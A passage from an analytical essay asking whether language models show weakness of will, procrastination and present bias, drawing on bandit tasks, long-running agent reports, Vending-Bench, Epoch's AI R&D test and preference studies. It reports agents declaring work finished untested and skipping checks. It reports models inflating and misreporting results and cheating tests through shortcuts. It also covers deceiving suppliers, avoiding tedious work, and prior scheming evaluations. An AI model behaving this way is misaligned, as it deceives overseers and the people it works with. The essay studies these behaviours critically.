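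Rewording and distraction made almost no difference, and models kept to their answers 98 to 100 percent of the time. Temptation had more effect. Depending on how the researcher sampled the answers, Qwen2.5 7B stayed consistent in 96 or 97 percent of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 94 to 96 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B in 83 to 88 percent. The kind of temptation mattered a good deal. These are the figures when each model gave its single most likely answer:

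| Model | Many people disagree | Wrong option in a list | Negated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99% | 95% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 93% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 83% | 75% |

Yang calls the benchmark preliminary, coarse and "way too simplistic", and says it is too easy even for small models. These models are also far from the strongest available.

More fundamentally, the benchmark may not measure weakness of will. An akratic person acts while still judging that another action is better. A model that first answers "Paris" and later "London" has given two judgments, and nothing shows that it still held the first when it gave the second. It also had nothing to gain by answering "London", so it is hard to see what tempted it. Social pressure, which most resembles a temptation, had little effect. The negated question had the most effect on Llama and GPT-4o-mini, but it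 is also the most confusing of the three, so some of the failures may be misunderstandings.

A model that drops a correct answer because of how someone phrases a question is unreliable, but it is better described as suggestible than as weak-willed. To test for weakness of will, a researcher could reward the model for giving an answer it had called wrong and, at the same time, ask which answer it believed.

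Yang also asked 11 models whether scheming is the best course of action, all things considered. All of them said it wasn't. Yet in earlier tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, some of the same models had behaved as if they were scheming. Yang considers this a strong sign of akrasia. But several of the models allowed for exceptions, and a general opinion about scheming isn't a judgment about a particular case. As in Aristotle's distinction, a model may hold the general belief but fail to recognise, during a task, that what it is doing counts as scheming.

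### Why a model might not follow its own reasoning

That leaves the bandit task as the best candidate for akrasia, since the model worked out what to do moments before doing something else. This has at least three possible explanations. The model may have conflicting motives, with a pull toward familiar rewards overriding its better judgment. It may be unable to use the result of a calculation when making its final choice. Or the calculation may have been for show, with no influence on the choice.

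The grid-world study provides evidence that a model's written reasoning affects its choices rather than being only a performance. Okcu and colleagues took reasoning from one situation and inserted it into another where the model had chosen a different move. The model then gave the move that matched the inserted reasoning an average probability of 60 to 67 percent, and its original move only 13 to 17 percent. Adding one sentence in favour of the model's second choice often changed its move. It did so every time when the model had given its original move a probability below 70 percent, and in 62.5 percent of cases when that probability was at least 95 percent. A neutral sentence changed the move in fewer than 10 percent of cases.

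However, the model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning. The choice had almost always settled before the model stated a decision, by a median of 523 tokens. So even when the earlier reasoning determines the choice, much of the later reasoning can make no difference to it. The Gemma model might likewise have settled on green before it finished its calculations, though nobody has shown that it did.

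We can assess the idea that the model can't carry its calculation through by imagining that a code interpreter, a tool that runs programs, takes the last step. The program would read the model's scores and press the button with the highest one. It would be right whenever the model's reasoning was correct, because that is how the researchers defined correct reasoning. The share of right choices would rise from 22 percent to nearly 90, closing the gap. So the model had the knowledge it needed, and the only missing step was finding the largest number in a short list.

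We can't infer from the program's success why the model fails to take the last step itself. The model may have no conflicting motive and simply slip, but the same remedy would also work for an akratic person, just as automatic enrolment gets Ruth into the pension plan whatever was stopping her.

If the model merely lost track of its calculation, its mistakes should be spread over all the wrong buttons. Instead, when its reasoning was correct, it made the greedy choice more than five times as often as it made any other mistake. This suggests a bias toward buttons that have paid, but a bias need not be a motive. The smallest Gemma model had a different bias. When its history was filled with repeated presses of a single button, it chose the most frequent button 96 percent of the time, even when another had paid more. That looks like a habit of continuing a pattern, which is what language models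 first learn to do, and it would be odd to say the model *wanted* the frequent button.

The published example also doesn't quite fit the definition of akrasia, because the model's final judgment and its action agreed. It concluded that green was best and pressed green, although that conclusion contradicted the scores it had just written down. The example comes close to Davidson's account, in which the akratic person never reaches the unconditional judgment. It fits Socrates' view even better, because the model seems to have been wrong about which quantity was larger. If most of the greedy errors are like this one, the gap is between two parts of the model's reasoning, and calling it a gap between judgment and action is misleading.

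A biased slip therefore seems the most likely explanation for the bandit results, but a fairly simple experiment could test it. Researchers could run the model's algorithm in a code interpreter, show the model the answer and let it make the final choice. A model that had merely slipped should accept the correction. If it kept finding reasons to press green even with no calculation left to do, a conflicting motive would be much harder to deny.

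## Whether AI agents stop early, skip checks or overstate success

Companies now give language models jobs that last hours or days, such as building an application. Developers and evaluators have described agents that stop before finishing, skip checks, or overstate their success. People do these things too, sometimes because a task or a result feels bad.

Most of these descriptions come from people who were trying to fix a product or compare models, and they rarely changed one thing at a time. Their reports are good evidence that the behaviour occurs, and sometimes that a remedy works, but weak evidence about why it occurs, since several causes could usually explain it.

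### Declaring a project finished

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so developers split long projects into sessions. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* explains that each session starts with no memory of the one before, and compares this to engineers working in shifts who remember nothing from the previous shift.

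In that post, from November 2025, Justin Young described how Claude would look over a partly built project, see that earlier sessions had made progress, and declare the job done. *Harness Engineering*, a response from the software company Cheesecake Labs, describes an agent that sent a single request to a web service, got a reply, and called the integration finished. A summary of Young's post, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, adds that agents often marked features as complete without testing them from start to finish.

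The most likely reason agents stop early is that they lack information. An engineer who found a working application but no handover notes might also assume it was complete. Training may contribute, if the scoring doesn't distinguish finished work from work that only looks finished. The model may also be imitating people, who often end lists of completed work by announcing success. Nobody has determined how much each of these causes contributes.

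None of them requires dread. Ruth dreads the form more each month because she remembers having put it off. An agent starting a new session has no memory of the project, so it can't have learned to avoid it. It also isn't postponing work, because it has concluded that the project is finished.

Skipping tests looks more like the behaviour of the investors who logged in less when they expected bad news. To find out whether agents also avoid bad news, developers could compare how often agents skip tests on code that probably works and on code that probably doesn't. An agent that just tends to hand in work early should skip tests equally often on both.

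Anthropic's remedies included a list of required features, a progress file that each session reads, and tests in a real browser, according to ZenML, a maker of machine-learning tools. Developers can also prevent the agent from deciding for itself when to stop. Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* describes a command that makes a second model check whether Claude has met a stated goal whenever Claude tries to stop, and sends Claude back to work if it hasn't. Anthropic later gave planning, building and evaluation to separate agents, InfoQ (2026) reports. One reason was that agents were over-confident when they graded their own work, according to *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, a summary of Anthropic's research. These remedies would help regardless of why agents fail in these ways, so their success is little evidence for any particular cause.

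Newer models work for longer, but they still stop too soon on some tasks. In 2026, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and colleagues gave a system running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 worth of computing for each. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report by *Nature*, says that the system left much of the time and computing unused, settled on hypotheses too early and reviewed its own work too leniently. The researchers who wrote the original papers gave its two attempts 2 and 1 out of 6. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes a customer that trusts Claude Fable 5 to work through the night, but this is a success story on the company's own website.

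### Hurrying near the context limit

That customer, Cognition, makes a coding agent called Devin. While rebuilding Devin around Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cognition found that the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it seemed to be running out of room in its context window. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) calls this "context anxiety". The model often had plenty of room left, but its very precise estimates of how many tokens (words or parts of words) remained were consistently too low.

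Cognition put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt, because reminders at the beginning alone didn't work. It also turned on a window of a million tokens but used only 200,000 of them. After using 150,000 tokens, the agent can use only 50,000 more, the same as with a 200,000-token window, but it appears to have 850,000 left. Cognition says the model behaved normally with the larger window.

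This is close to a controlled test, because it changes how much room there seems to be without changing how much there is. But Cognition gives no figures, and the version with the larger window may have differed in other ways. If the result is right, the model hurried because it misjudged how much room it had, not because it disliked the work, which was just as tedious with either window. Sonnet 4.5 did the job more thoroughly when it seemed to have more room, whereas a person who procrastinates tends to use extra time to delay further.

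The model also wrote more notes as its context window filled up, and sometimes spent more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem. It had a good reason to write things down, because it was about to lose its memory of the earlier work, though its notes left out important details. This makes its note-taking different from Ruth reorganising her kitchen to avoid her desk, even if the two might look alike.

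Cognition suspects that training taught the model to track how many tokens its actions use. If training attempts end when the context window is full and unfinished work gets no reward, a model would learn to wrap up before the limit. That would explain the hurry, but Cognition didn't train the model and can only guess.

Anthropic saw the same hurrying and responded with context resets, which let the agent carry on in a fresh context window. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when it used the same set-up with Claude Opus 4.5, the hurrying was gone and the resets had become "dead weight". Anthropic may have trained the habit out on purpose, or it may have disappeared as a side effect of other changes.

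### A vending machine and a late delivery

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether models could keep a simple business going. The agent started with $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day. The agent had to email suppliers, stock the machine, set prices and collect the takings. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and one person did the task for five hours as a comparison.

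| | Average final net worth | Lowest final net worth | Fewest items sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

The bad runs usually began when the agent tried to stock an order on the morning of the delivery date its supplier had given, before the goods had arrived. They came later that day, so the agent needed only to wait or check again. Instead, in one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed, then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI. In another, o3-mini wrote out the names of its tools for about 1,300 messages instead of using them. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it had only a few dollars left when it still had about half its money.

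The parts of this that read like despair may only show a model continuing a text in the style in which it began. In human writing, an alarmed email that gets no answer is often followed by a more alarmed one. Gemini 2.0 Flash even recovered this way. After declaring that the business had failed, it began a story about an agent that "reluctantly checks its inbox". While writing it, the model noticed that the goods had arrived and went back to selling them.

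The errors also don't fit information avoidance, which protects hopeful beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors were pessimistic, and checking its balance would have shown that its situation was better.

A full memory doesn't seem to explain the failures either. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, though nine averages are weak evidence.

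The behavior closest to procrastination appeared when Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini. The model had more money to work with but did not sell more. It seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day, and they suggest that it lacked the pressure of a recurring cost. But the fee was due whether or not the model worked, so removing it hardly changed what the model could gain by working. The waiting could also have come from a habit of repeating the last action, like that of the smallest Gemma model in the bandit task. With five runs and very uneven results, the lack of improvement could be chance.

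The strongest models no longer fail in this way. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor to the original test, simulates a full year and includes dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. The best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. The new version also provides better tools for notes and reminders, which may explain some of the improvement. As of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 15,515 dollars, but Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about 63,000 dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

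Newer models don't always do better. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November 2026. It bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. The model had recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it, and it treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. An agent that expects traps has a reason to order little, though in a person the same behaviour might look like fear of failure. 新智元 points out that the model's suspicion was partly correct, since suppliers in the test may cheat or go out of business, according to its published description.

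### Reporting more success than there was

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method for improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Epoch compared their methods with a human-designed one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable's did not improve performance.

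Their write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, so a useless method could look good by luck. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average. Fable's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both reports also described in detail methods that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on.

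Training that rewards impressive results could produce such reports, and so could imitation of published papers, which tend to emphasise what worked and what is new. Owen and Bye say it is unclear to what extent the models were cheating, confused or incoherent.

Self-deception of the kind in Brunnermeier and Parker's model fits this case less well. Fable wrote while working that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", so it had apparently not convinced itself that the method was good. Ruth avoids learning bad news by leaving her pension statement unopened, whereas Fable already had the bad news and left most of it out of the report.

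Better scores did not bring better reporting. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, got the highest score on Epoch's task, but it seems to have done so by remembering part of the human method, which it didn't credit. Other research agents have similar problems. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* covered a study of 135 AI-written papers, though an integrity problem need not be an exaggerated result. Not every agent fails this way, since the Princeton system caught its own fabrications and did not try to game its task.

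### Knowing that a shortcut isn't what the user wanted

Some agents cheat on a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work. A model's measured ability can depend heavily on how this cheating is counted. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to succeed at it half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, though its tests cannot reliably measure a figure that high. OpenAI also says in its documentation that the model sometimes cheats, as Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

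Ignorance of the rules may explain some cases, but not all. The transcripts from Epoch's experiment show that both models recognised that their repeats would falsely inflate their scores and ran them anyway. This looks more like akrasia than anything the model did in the bandit task, where it seemed to have miscalculated.

But a model can know what the user wants without judging it best to do that. A pupil who copies from her neighbour knows that the teacher would object. If she still thinks copying is the best way to pass, she is dishonest but not weak-willed. Similarly, a model that tells an evaluator that the user wouldn't have wanted a shortcut is describing the user's wishes, and it may have made that judgment only when asked. To show akrasia, the evaluator would need evidence that the model judged the honest course better, all things considered, when it cheated.

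Rewards in training are a simpler explanation. If a flawed test rewards shortcuts, training will strengthen them, whatever the model can say about them and even if they bring no relief. METR also thinks the wording of the task and the surrounding prompts can affect how often models cheat, so the rate isn't a fixed trait of the model.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives a more human-sounding explanation: models want to do what training rewards but don't want to think of themselves as bad, so they find excuses. This is one interpretation of the models' written reasoning, but a model trained on human text could produce excuses without having a self-image to protect.

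On this measure, too, progress has been uneven. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models but that Fable 5 regressed. It tested three more models in September 2026, and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for and earned more than any model except GPT-6 Astra. It isn't obvious that pressure toward coherence would tend to remove profitable dishonesty.

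## Whether language models discount like people and grow more coherent

Researchers can choose how a simulated agent discounts, but nobody wrote a discount function into a language model. To find out whether models weigh the present against the future as people do, researchers ask them the questions that psychologists ask people.

### Money now or money later

A typical question offers 31 dollars today or 85 dollars in a week. If someone discounts hyperbolically and finds a sum *S* today exactly as good as a larger sum *L* after *D* days, her discount rate is

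k = (L/S − 1)/D.

For this question, that gives a *k* of 0.25 per day. Anyone who takes the 31 has a higher *k*, and anyone who waits has a lower one. Answers to a few dozen questions narrow down a person's *k*.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, asked four models a standard set of 27 such questions. The models' *k* ranged from 0.0016 to 0.0025, compared with 0.013 for ordinary people in an earlier study. At these rates, 100 dollars in a month is worth 93 to 95 dollars today to the models and 72 to the people, so the models looked very patient.

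This patience depended on the method. For two small models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the researchers also adjusted the later sum in each question until the model changed its answer. By this measure, Qwen3-4B had a median *k* of 0.018 and was slightly less patient than people. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the researchers could find a switching point for only 10 of the 27 questions. It preferred 31 dollars today to 85 in a week, partly because of "potential inflation", and still did when the later sum was 620. That choice implies a *k* above 2.7, more than a thousand times the rate from the questionnaire.

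*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also found little order in models' choices. It varied both the delay and the premium for waiting, and estimated how each affected the chance that a model would wait. Someone who discounts the future should want a larger premium for a longer delay. Most of the models, including several that reasoned before answering, showed no such pattern. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, while Qwen3-4B needed a *smaller* premium for longer delays. Reasoning did make models more consistent on the paper's general tests of rational choice, so a lack of reasoning doesn't fully explain why their choices about delay showed so little order.

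Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models a list of eight choices between a small earlier payment and a small later one, and asked at which choice they would switch to the later payment. In some trials they told the model to be future-oriented, and in others present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, were much more patient when told to be future-oriented. GPT-4o shifted in the opposite direction. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, which could equally be a stable preference or a stock reply. Llama 3.1 8B's answers were scattered.

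If a sentence in the prompt can make the two models that followed the instructions patient or impatient, they may have no discount rate of their own, only one for each character they play. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to answer as a heroin user, it chose to wait 117 days for 54 dollars rather than take the same amount immediately, saying that waiting might help with impulse control.

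*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of human-like discounting. It offered models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, it estimated the later sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum was $2,000, the delay halved the value of money. GPT-4o's curve was very close to hyperbolic. Across models, the hyperbolic formula fitted better as scale increased, while the exponential one fitted worse.

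However, Mazeika and colleagues left out of their main analysis any model whose answers gave no consistent curve. Tak and colleagues' results suggest that this could exclude many small models. A hyperbolic curve is also weak evidence of time inconsistency, because in people much of the curve seems to come from difficulty with the arithmetic. The better test keeps the gap between payments fixed and delays both equally. Tak and colleagues included some questions of this kind, such as two weeks against four, but their analysis used only the length of the gap and the size of the premium, so it couldn't detect present bias.

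The curve may come from imitation, since models learn from text by people who discount hyperbolically and from textbooks that describe this tendency. A larger model should reproduce both more faithfully, whether or not anything in it resembles impatience.

### Choosing a means that comes too late

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also ran a test with a right answer. They asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years, and usually stated a time horizon for the decision. If the horizon is one, two or five years, only the smaller sum arrives in time, so a model that picks the larger one has chosen a means that can't achieve the goal.

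With a two-year horizon, Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum 82 percent of the time. A later version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose it 50 percent of the time because it almost always took whichever option came first. Only the leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family, were right in at least 95 percent of cases.

The Claude models could have passed either by reasoning about when the money would arrive or by using a crude rule, "under ten years, take the short-term option". The larger sum arrives in exactly ten years, so a model would switch at the same point either way. Rios-Sialer and colleagues think the models used the rule. The smaller Claude models' answers began to depend on the order of the options when the horizon was 20 or 50 years, which is better evidence against those models. Claude Opus 4.7 remained almost perfectly consistent.

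When the prompt gave no horizon, the order of the options also strongly affected some models' choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the larger sum 94 percent of the time when that option came second and 17 percent when it came first. Its average of 55 percent therefore mostly reflects the order of the options rather than moderate patience.

### Changing a model's patience from inside

The same researchers looked for the source of these choices inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. A simple classifier distinguished short-term from long-term options using the model's internal activations, with up to 99 percent accuracy. The researchers then turned the difference between the two sets of activations into a vector, a fixed list of numbers, and added it to the activations at one layer while the model ran.

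At layer 22, adding the vector multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, from roughly even to 4 to 1. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. The model's open-ended advice changed too, from dealing with emergencies to long-term strategy. Steering somewhat more strongly made the model's writing worse. The best layers for changing the preference were not the best for reading it, so finding where a model represents time doesn't show where to intervene.

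A developer might therefore be able to adjust a model's patience fairly directly, which nobody can do with a person. But the evidence is suggestive and comes from one small model, and the adjustment only makes long-term answers more or less likely. It wouldn't stop a model from making one plan on Monday and another on Tuesday.

### Is a choice about money a guide to work?

Even in people, choices about money don't reliably predict procrastination. The Berkeley students showed almost no present bias about money and modest present bias about work, and in the Paris study only the discounting of effort predicted who was late with their forms. The problem is worse with language models, because the model never receives the money and has nothing to spend it on.

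A model's stated preferences may not motivate it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes and worked out a ranking for each model. The rankings correctly predicted 94 percent of the choices held back for testing. But *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found that appealing to these preferences did not reliably improve models' work.

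Wang and colleagues made 20 models do the work they chose. In one experiment, a model could do either a short version of a task or one twice as long, such as converting 20 temperatures to Celsius or 40. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues. For the same amount of text, models usually chose the short version more often when the task was tedious. This aversion to tedium was stronger in more capable models. Among the nine that always reason before answering, its correlation with a general measure of capability was 0.83. Among the nine that didn't reason, the correlation was 0.58, which could be due to chance.

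This is much closer to Ruth's hour with the form than any question about money is. The experiment still doesn't show neglect, because the models had no reason to think the longer version was better. Nobody needed the extra temperatures, and a model might reasonably have assumed that 20 was enough. The models also had to start at once, so they couldn't put the work off. The experiment does suggest that a model could be very patient about money and still avoid dull work.

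Researchers could learn more by watching a model wait than by asking whether it would. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) adapts the experiments in which children could eat one marshmallow now or hold out for two. It follows models through simulated minutes and analyses what affects how long they wait. The models have repeated chances to give in, as Ruth does every evening, but waiting for a treat differs from starting a chore.

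### More consistent preferences

If models are already under pressure to become coherent, more capable models should have more consistent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with 23 models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, then repeated the question with the order reversed.

They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

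Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76 percent of the time. The better this formula predicts the choices, the closer the model comes to having a single ranking of everything on the list.

The fit improved steadily with scale, and circular preferences, like those of the agent that paid for taxi rides round California, became rarer. Random answers would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. The largest models had them in less than 1 percent of sets.

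Mazeika and colleagues also asked whether models value means for the sake of ends. They described situations that could lead to a good or a bad result with different probabilities. If the good result is worth 10 and the bad one nothing, a situation with a 70 percent chance of the good result should be worth 7. Larger models came closer to this pattern, and it disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. So larger models seem better at endorsing the right means, at least in the preferences they state.

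Whether the models would choose according to their rankings is less clear. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest only a little over 60 percent of the time.

### Doubts about the trend

Several later studies have found that models' preferences are less coherent than this. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models made fairly coherent trade-offs between risk and return when choosing investments, but that irrelevant features of the question also swayed them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to judge amounts as well as rankings. If a model judges that someone would pay 30 dollars for one item and 20 for another, it should also judge that she would pay 10 to swap the second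 for the first. The models' answers weren't consistent enough in this way for a single utility function to describe them. However, the models were judging what a person wants, so the inconsistency may reflect poor estimation more than conflicting desires.

Wang and colleagues provide the most useful check because they tested newer models, which had to carry out their choices. When the models chose which of two questions to answer, the more capable ones again had fewer circular preferences (a correlation of −0.67 across the 20 models). But some models strongly favoured the option in a particular position, first or second, and this produces circular preferences when the order is random. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation weakened to −0.43, which could be chance. For a set of professional tasks, the correlation without those models was only −0.25.

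Wang and colleagues reply that a model that favours whichever option comes first is incoherent, whatever the reason. That is fair, since a trader who controlled the order of the options could exploit it. But the argument about coherence pressure predicts that models will resolve conflicts between their preferences. A model that stops favouring the first option needn't have done that, and has mainly become better at reading the question.

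In the same set of models, the more capable ones had more consistent preferences but also a stronger aversion to tedious work. All 20 models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, which a model can do even if its preferences are perfectly consistent. This avoidance resembles investors' reluctance to look at their losses, except that here the bad news would upset the user.

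### The same mistake or a different one each time

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion from Mazeika and colleagues. They asked whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time, as it would if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or unpredictably. To find out, they had models attempt the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

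error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model answers twice:

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 and 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 100% |
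| 10 and 14 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 50% |

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the same idea that works with probabilities.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This could have been because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were clearly more incoherent but about as accurate.

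Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones on both easy and hard questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were as inconsistent as those of smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. As they made the networks larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

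Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents than by steadily pursuing a bad goal. They concede that they haven't tested why variance grows, and that a badly specified training goal could still make bias outweigh variance. The commercial models they tested date from 2025 and have since been replaced by stronger ones.

### How far the results conflict

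The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the variance falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, and a large model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2. The large model has half the variance, but its error-incoherence is 67 percent, compared with 40 percent for the small model.

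The tasks also differed. Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked for a single letter, while Hägele and colleagues found the most incoherence after long reasoning or many actions. Mazeika and colleagues also combined repeated answers to each question before checking whether a utility function fitted, which removes much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in proportion to the size of the group. A model could therefore have a clear ranking of outcomes on average and still make random errors during a long task. An agent usually can't average its attempts, because it can't undo its earlier actions.

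Neither study measures whether an agent defeats its own ends, which is the sense of coherence that matters most for neglect. Ruth has watched television instead of filling in the form on about 330 evenings. Her error is all bias and no variance, so her error-incoherence is zero. If she were less consistent, her error-incoherence would be higher, but she would probably have filled in the form.

Random failures matter more when an agent gets only one chance to act. If an agent nearly always tests its code but happens to skip the test before a release, it has failed to do something it endorses, even if it would have run the test on the next attempt.
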